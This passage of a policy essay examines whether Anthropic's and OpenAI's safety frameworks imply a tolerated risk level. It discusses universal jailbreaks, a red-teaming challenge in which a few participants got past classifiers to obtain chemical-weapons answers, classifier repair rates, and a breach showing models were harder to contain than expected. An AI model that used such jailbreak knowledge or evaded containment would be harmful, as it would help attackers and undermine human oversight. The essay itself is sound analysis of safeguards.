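In cybersecurity, OpenAI acted as readily when it was unsure whether Astra had reached Critical as it had when it was unsure whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High, although the Critical requirements were heavier. The Hugging Face breach gave OpenAI a second reason for caution, but its handling of Astra is still the best evidence that either company has applied a higher threshold as written when a model approached it.

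Anthropic's next revision may make the RSP somewhat firmer again. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (UA.News, citing TechCrunch) reports that the company does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. It was considering a change to the RSP to keep people in control of that work. The change would restrict automation that Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to pursue, as its models were getting close to being capable of it.

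## Is there an accepted level of risk behind the thresholds?

Neither Anthropic's framework nor OpenAI's gives a figure for acceptable risk, so evidence that either developer works to a risk target would have to come from its other statements or its conduct. Anthropic came closest to a figure in its Safeguards Report for Claude Opus 4, where it also explained why it had no precise target.

### "Significant obstacles"

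The ASL-3 Standard required Anthropic to make its models robust to persistent attempts at misuse, which meant deciding how much robustness was enough. Anthropic wrote that a quantitative target was difficult to identify. There are no solid real-world statistics on weapons made with AI help, so the company could not make confident numerical statements about the chance of a catastrophe or the damage to expect.

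Anthropic settled on a largely qualitative interpretation of the standard. It had to identify the most likely ways AI could help individuals make or obtain a weapon and use it, and place "significant obstacles" in those paths. It worried most about people finding a universal jailbreak online, which is a prompting method that bypasses a model's protections across a whole subject. When Anthropic first made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use such jailbreaks. It judged that it had met the standard because they had become significantly harder to develop or obtain. But a company can show that attacks have become harder without knowing whether they are hard enough.

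Anthropic considered and rejected two stricter interpretations of the RSP, which would have required it to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, or to make its safeguards 100% effective against the paths it had identified. It rejected them partly because the RSP did not clearly require either, and its rules on monitoring and quick repair implied that some attacks would get through. Anthropic also argued that the RSP called for "proportional" measures, and that extreme ones could bring "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits" and divert effort from other safety work.

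A developer with a risk limit would also accept imperfect safeguards, because any limit above zero allows some failures. The argument about proportion fits a limit less well, because a developer with a limit keeps adding protections, or holds the model back, until the remaining risk is low enough. A developer that weighs benefits against drawbacks stops when the next protection's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and accepts whatever risk is left.

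The RSP required Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that a system was operating "within the accepted risk range". In an appendix that matches each requirement to a response, Anthropic pointed to its plans for continuing assessment. It would watch for new threats, public jailbreaks, leaked credentials and a black market in jailbreaks, but it gave no values that would put the system outside the range. If something changed materially, the Responsible Scaling Officer had to investigate and correct it within 30 days. Anthropic gave examples of corrective measures but did not commit to any. It redacted parts of the document and kept the details of its threat models internal, so it may have a range that outsiders cannot see.

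Anthropic treated a 2.8-fold uplift in its planning trial as acceptable, which also hints at an accepted level of risk. But converting that multiple into an amount of risk requires an estimate of the risk without the model. If the yearly chance of a successful attack were 1 in 100,000 without the model, a 2.8-fold uplift would add 1.8 in 100,000. If it were 1 in 1,000, the same uplift would add 1.8 in 1,000, a hundred times as much.

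### One day in five to ten

Anthropic came closest to stating a tolerance in a forecast about jailbreaks. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most 37 to 73 days a year. A jailbreak counted as publicly known if a simple internet search would turn it up, and as highly effective if it left most of the model's ability intact.

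Anthropic based this figure on the strength of its defences, rather than starting with a limit on risk and working out how many days that allowed. Jailbreaks were hard to find, the classifiers blocked so few subjects that ordinary users had little reason to look for one, and the company expected to notice and fix any that appeared. It added that if jailbreaks turned out to be far more common, it would very likely notice and "consider costly remediations as needed to keep the risk low". This is close to a limit, but Anthropic gave no values for "far more" or "low", and it promised only to consider the remedies.

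The forecast implies more or less protection depending on what an attacker needs. The table's figures are for a jailbreak that works on 10% to 20% of days, and the second row is calculated as if each day were independent of the others.

| What the attacker needs | What the forecast implies |
|---|---|
| One day's help, on a day the attacker cannot choose | 80% to 90% of attackers get nothing |
| One day's help, at any time in the next 30 days | At least 96% of attackers get it |
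| 20 days' help, spread over any period | Collecting it takes 100 to 200 days instead of 20 |
| 20 days' help in a row | Almost nobody gets it, unless a jailbreak goes unrepaired for weeks |

Anthropic thought that novices would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which puts them in one of the last two rows. It provisionally set aside shorter consultations, while acknowledging that someone might draw up a useful plan quickly and carry it out without the model. If attackers worked that way, the second row would apply and the forecast would not be very reassuring. If each jailbreak lasted several days, the gaps between them would be longer, and some attackers would have to wait more than a month.

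The length of each lapse also matters. Anthropic estimated that it could often fix a jailbreak in one to ten days, but that a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months. If each jailbreak lasted five days, a new one every 25 to 50 days would fit the forecast. A single 50-day jailbreak would also fit, and it could help an attacker for weeks.

Getting from jailbreaks to catastrophic risk takes several more numbers. For this one path,

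*extra expected deaths per year = N × q × Δp × H*,

where

- *N* is the number of people who try to make such a weapon in a year;
- *q* is the share of them who get enough help past the safeguards;
- *Δp* is how much that help raises their chance of success;
- *H* is the number of deaths if they succeed.

Anthropic's forecast is relevant only to *q*, and as the first table shows, it does not determine the value of *q*. The two cases below use invented numbers, with *q* set at 10% to 20%.

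| | Milder case | Graver case |
|---|---|---|
| People who try, *N* | 1 | 10 |
| Added chance of success, *Δp* | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Deaths if they succeed, *H* | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths a year without safeguards | 1 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths a year with *q* at 10% to 20% | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1,000 to 2,000 |

The same forecast could therefore mean less than one expected death a year or more than a thousand. A company with a limit of 100 expected deaths a year could be well within it or far over it. Anthropic's complaint about missing statistics is justified, since nobody knows these values. But Anthropic could still have stated the range it assumed for each one, so that outsiders could see which assumption mattered most.

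The forecast also covers only one of the seven routes Anthropic considered. In the other six, an attacker finds a private jailbreak, buys one, exploits a customer's exemption from the classifiers, steals the model's weights, uses weights that someone else stole and shared, or asks questions that seem innocent. Anthropic called these less likely and gave no figures for them.

### Four people out of 339

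Some of the evidence behind the forecast came from a public challenge in which Anthropic asked people to get a model with an earlier set of classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. This suggests that the commenter on Karnofsky's essay who guessed about ten hours was too pessimistic, although Opus 4 had different classifiers.

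Four of the 339 participants in this one challenge succeeded, or 1.2%, but that percentage is not the chance that an attack would succeed. One person who finds a jailbreak can publish it for everyone, so for public jailbreaks the number of people who succeed matters more than the percentage. A grader also gave the participants feedback on their answers, and a real attacker would lack that help. Those who solved the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of feedback. Even after answering the other seven questions, nobody solved the last one in under three hours of work.

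Fifty hours of skilled work is a measurable obstacle. Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or $520 an hour for someone who took 50 hours. But the RSP's weapons threshold was written for an attacker with funding and up to a year, and 50 hours is about 2.5% of a working year. How much this would hinder people who want such weapons depends on whether they are good at jailbreaking or can hire someone who is.

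Anthropic also relied on fixing jailbreaks quickly. In one experiment, it trained classifiers on variations of the attacks from the first half of a red-teaming exercise and tested them on the second half. The share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days.

Jailbroken answers also tended to be worse, earning about 69% of the points that an unguarded model's answers did across the eight questions. As Anthropic pointed out, that figure probably exaggerates the loss in quality, because participants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark. On the second question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher, at 4.8 points to the unguarded model's 4.4.

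Anthropic tested the loss of quality more directly in a small trial. It gave 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no experience of biology up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. A third of them had only the internet, a third had an unguarded model, and a third had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The people with the jailbreak did no better than those with the internet, despite having an extra day because of technical problems. Those with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. Groups of eight are too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that every jailbreak would be as weak. If most were that weak, having a jailbreak publicly available for a day would be much less dangerous than having no safeguards for a day.

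Just before the launch, the new classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 attempts that used known jailbreaking techniques. They also blocked all the material from an internal trial on planning an attack. These are strong results, but Anthropic did not say what score would have stopped the launch, although it had published several such cutoffs for the model's dangerous abilities.

### "Sufficiently minimize"

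OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has more places where a number could go. For each way that a model could cause severe harm, OpenAI chooses safeguards, decides how to measure them and sets "an efficacy threshold". Staff then assess the residual risk, and the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework does not give the efficacy thresholds or an acceptable residual risk. The word "sufficiently" implies that some risk above the minimum is acceptable, and the group has to decide how much.

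OpenAI also instructs the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk. A company would give the same instruction whether it was maximising its benefits within a risk limit or merely trying to meet a loose standard with little effort.

This vagueness is common across the industry. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers on whether they had defined a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. The other nine, including Anthropic, scored below 10%, although Anthropic's framework had the highest overall score. None of the twelve set a meaningful numerical standard for protections against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

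Most of the companies did describe, at least in part, the harms they wanted to prevent. Meta listed catastrophic outcomes for each kind of risk, and xAI specified more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. These descriptions include the size of a harm but not its acceptable probability. A company that would accept a one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths each year could use the same words as one that would accept a one-in-a-million chance. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field, but they want companies to state explicit tolerances, partly so that outsiders can see when a company weakens its standards.

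European rules now require more. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the EU's code of practice for AI developers with the companies' own frameworks. Under the code, signatories must establish "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk" and explain how these guide their decisions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must estimate the probability and severity of each risk and compare the estimates with criteria set beforehand.

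In May 2026 OpenAI added a compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to meet the code. In it, OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. So at least one developer believes it can make the kind of estimate that Anthropic had found infeasible to make with confidence a year earlier. But the framework gives neither the estimates nor the "acceptable levels" that residual risk must not exceed. It relies on tiers that describe what a model can do. For biological weapons, the second and third tiers repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word.

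The same document contains OpenAI's most direct support for the risk-limit reading. OpenAI says it adds "safety margins" when deciding whether to accept residual risk, and gives the example of having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. On this account, precautionary activations keep risk comfortably below an acceptable level. However, OpenAI gave this explanation about ten months after it launched ChatGPT agent, in a document meant to satisfy laws that require a procedure for accepting risk. Nobody can tell how large the margin is, either, without knowing the acceptable level of risk it is measured from.

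### Fixed baselines and competitor clauses

Anthropic did set a baseline for measuring harm. In a footnote, it defined harm as what advanced AI adds to a world where attackers have only the tools of 2023. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 1 in 10,000 with those tools, 3 in 10,000 with models that anyone can now download, and 4 in 10,000 with Anthropic's model without safeguards. Anthropic's model then adds 3 in 10,000 compared with the 2023 tools, but only 1 in 10,000 compared with what attackers can already get.

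The 2023 baseline is therefore stricter, and it keeps the standard from loosening as other companies release more dangerous models. The RSP was less clear, since its red-teaming requirement compared a model with "other available tools" and gave no date. But a fixed baseline does not determine how much added harm is too much.

Both companies have clauses that let them relax their requirements when a rival lacks safeguards, and these clauses undermine a fixed baseline. Anthropic justified its clause by arguing that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" (quoted in Stelling et al.). OpenAI must "rigorously" confirm that the risk landscape has changed before it uses its clause. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's clause when it was published.

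Judging a model only by the risk it adds to what other models already cause can go wrong even if every calculation is correct. Suppose one unguarded model creates 20 units of risk a year. Attackers need only one, so a second unguarded model adds perhaps 1 unit. The second developer correctly calculates this and drops its safeguards, and total risk rises to 21. If the first developer then protects its model, attackers switch to the second and the total stays near 20. The first developer can now make the same calculation and drop its safeguards again. Each of these decisions to drop safeguards adds only about 1 unit, but the public faces about 20 throughout.

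OpenAI's conditions only partly prevent this. They require that overall risk not meaningfully rise and that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival. But a company might not consider a rise from 20 to 21 meaningful, and almost any safeguards would make it more protective than a rival that has none.

OpenAI can also take its rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, its considerations include "the baseline risk from other deployments", such as how well rivals protect models that have crossed a threshold. OpenAI must announce adjustments it makes under the clause, but it doesn't have to announce this routine judgement. Its standard could therefore drift with the rest of the industry without outsiders noticing. OpenAI used similar reasoning publicly when it released gpt-oss.

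Developers have good reason to consider what rivals do, because if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, a company that keeps costly safeguards may lose business without making anyone safer. But a developer that follows this reasoning lets its least careful competitor decide how much total risk it will tolerate. That level changes whenever the competitor changes, so it lacks the stability that an operative risk target requires. Anthropic's 2026 policy, which separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, makes this dependence on competitors more explicit.

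### What happens when safeguards improve

The documents do not state an accepted level of risk, so any evidence of one would have to come from developers' behaviour. The most useful evidence is how a developer responds when protection becomes better or cheaper, because at other times a developer that weighs costs against benefits can look the same as one that aims for a set level of risk.

Let *R₀* be a model's risk without safeguards, and suppose that each unit of safeguards cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion, so that *s* units leave a risk of *R₀e⁻ˢ*. Each unit costs *k*, and the developer values avoiding one unit of risk at *v*. It chooses *s* to minimise

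*ks + vR₀e⁻ˢ*.

If the model is dangerous enough to need any safeguards, the developer stops adding them when *vR₀e⁻ˢ = k*, which leaves a residual risk of

*R = k/v*.

On these assumptions, the residual risk does not depend on the model's own danger, *R₀*. A model twice as dangerous gets more safeguards and ends up with the same residual risk, as it would under a fixed limit. An outsider who could measure the risk at several launches would see a steady level and might conclude that the company had a target. But if the cost of safeguards halves, this developer buys more of them and the residual risk halves too. A developer held back by a fixed limit would leave the risk where it was and release sooner or more widely.

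There is no clear evidence that either company has done one or the other. What they have disclosed is suggestive at best.

Anthropic used smaller classifiers in production than in its red-teaming exercises and aimed for fewer false alarms. Even so, it reported that its release candidate blocked 98.3% of a set of previously successful attacks, compared with 93.1% for a system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. Anthropic seems to have used its progress partly to reduce the burden on customers and partly to strengthen protection, though a fixed risk limit would not have required stronger protection. But the older system was a prototype and Opus 4 was a new and more capable model, so the residual risk may have gone up or down. The comparison also used old attacks, which the newer classifiers may have been better prepared for.

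In the experiment on rapid repair, false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5% as the success rate of attacks fell. Anthropic thought it could probably reverse the increase by training on more harmless biology. For the deployed system, it said it might add layers of defence, use more powerful classifiers or pay larger bounties if jailbreaks became too easy. It did not mention relaxing any safeguards if jailbreaks became rarer than expected, though a company operating right at its limit would have reason to do so.

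OpenAI's launch of Astra shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from a new model. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra failed to refuse about a fifth as many requests as GPT-5.6 Sol did. If Astra was about five times as dangerous as Sol without safeguards, the residual risk stayed level, as it would under a limit. If it was twice as dangerous, the risk fell by more than half, and if it was ten times as dangerous, the risk doubled. These estimates assume that refusals were the only protection, but there were others.

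By November 2026 OpenAI had much better containment and monitoring than in July. A company that was operating at a limit and believed its risk had fallen would have sped up. OpenAI wrote instead that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases" but gave it more confidence to go ahead. It seems to have used the improvements to lower its risk rather than to release models faster. But the July breach had shown OpenAI that its models were harder to contain than it had thought, so it may only have been returning to a level of risk it already considered acceptable.

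In all of these cases, the model, the requirements or the company's view of the danger changed along with the safeguards. A cleaner test would follow one model under one policy as its safeguards improved, and compare how often people got past them, how many harmless requests they blocked and who had access. Anthropic committed to monitoring public jailbreaks and to reviewing the case for its safeguards at least once a year, so it should have much of the data for such a test.
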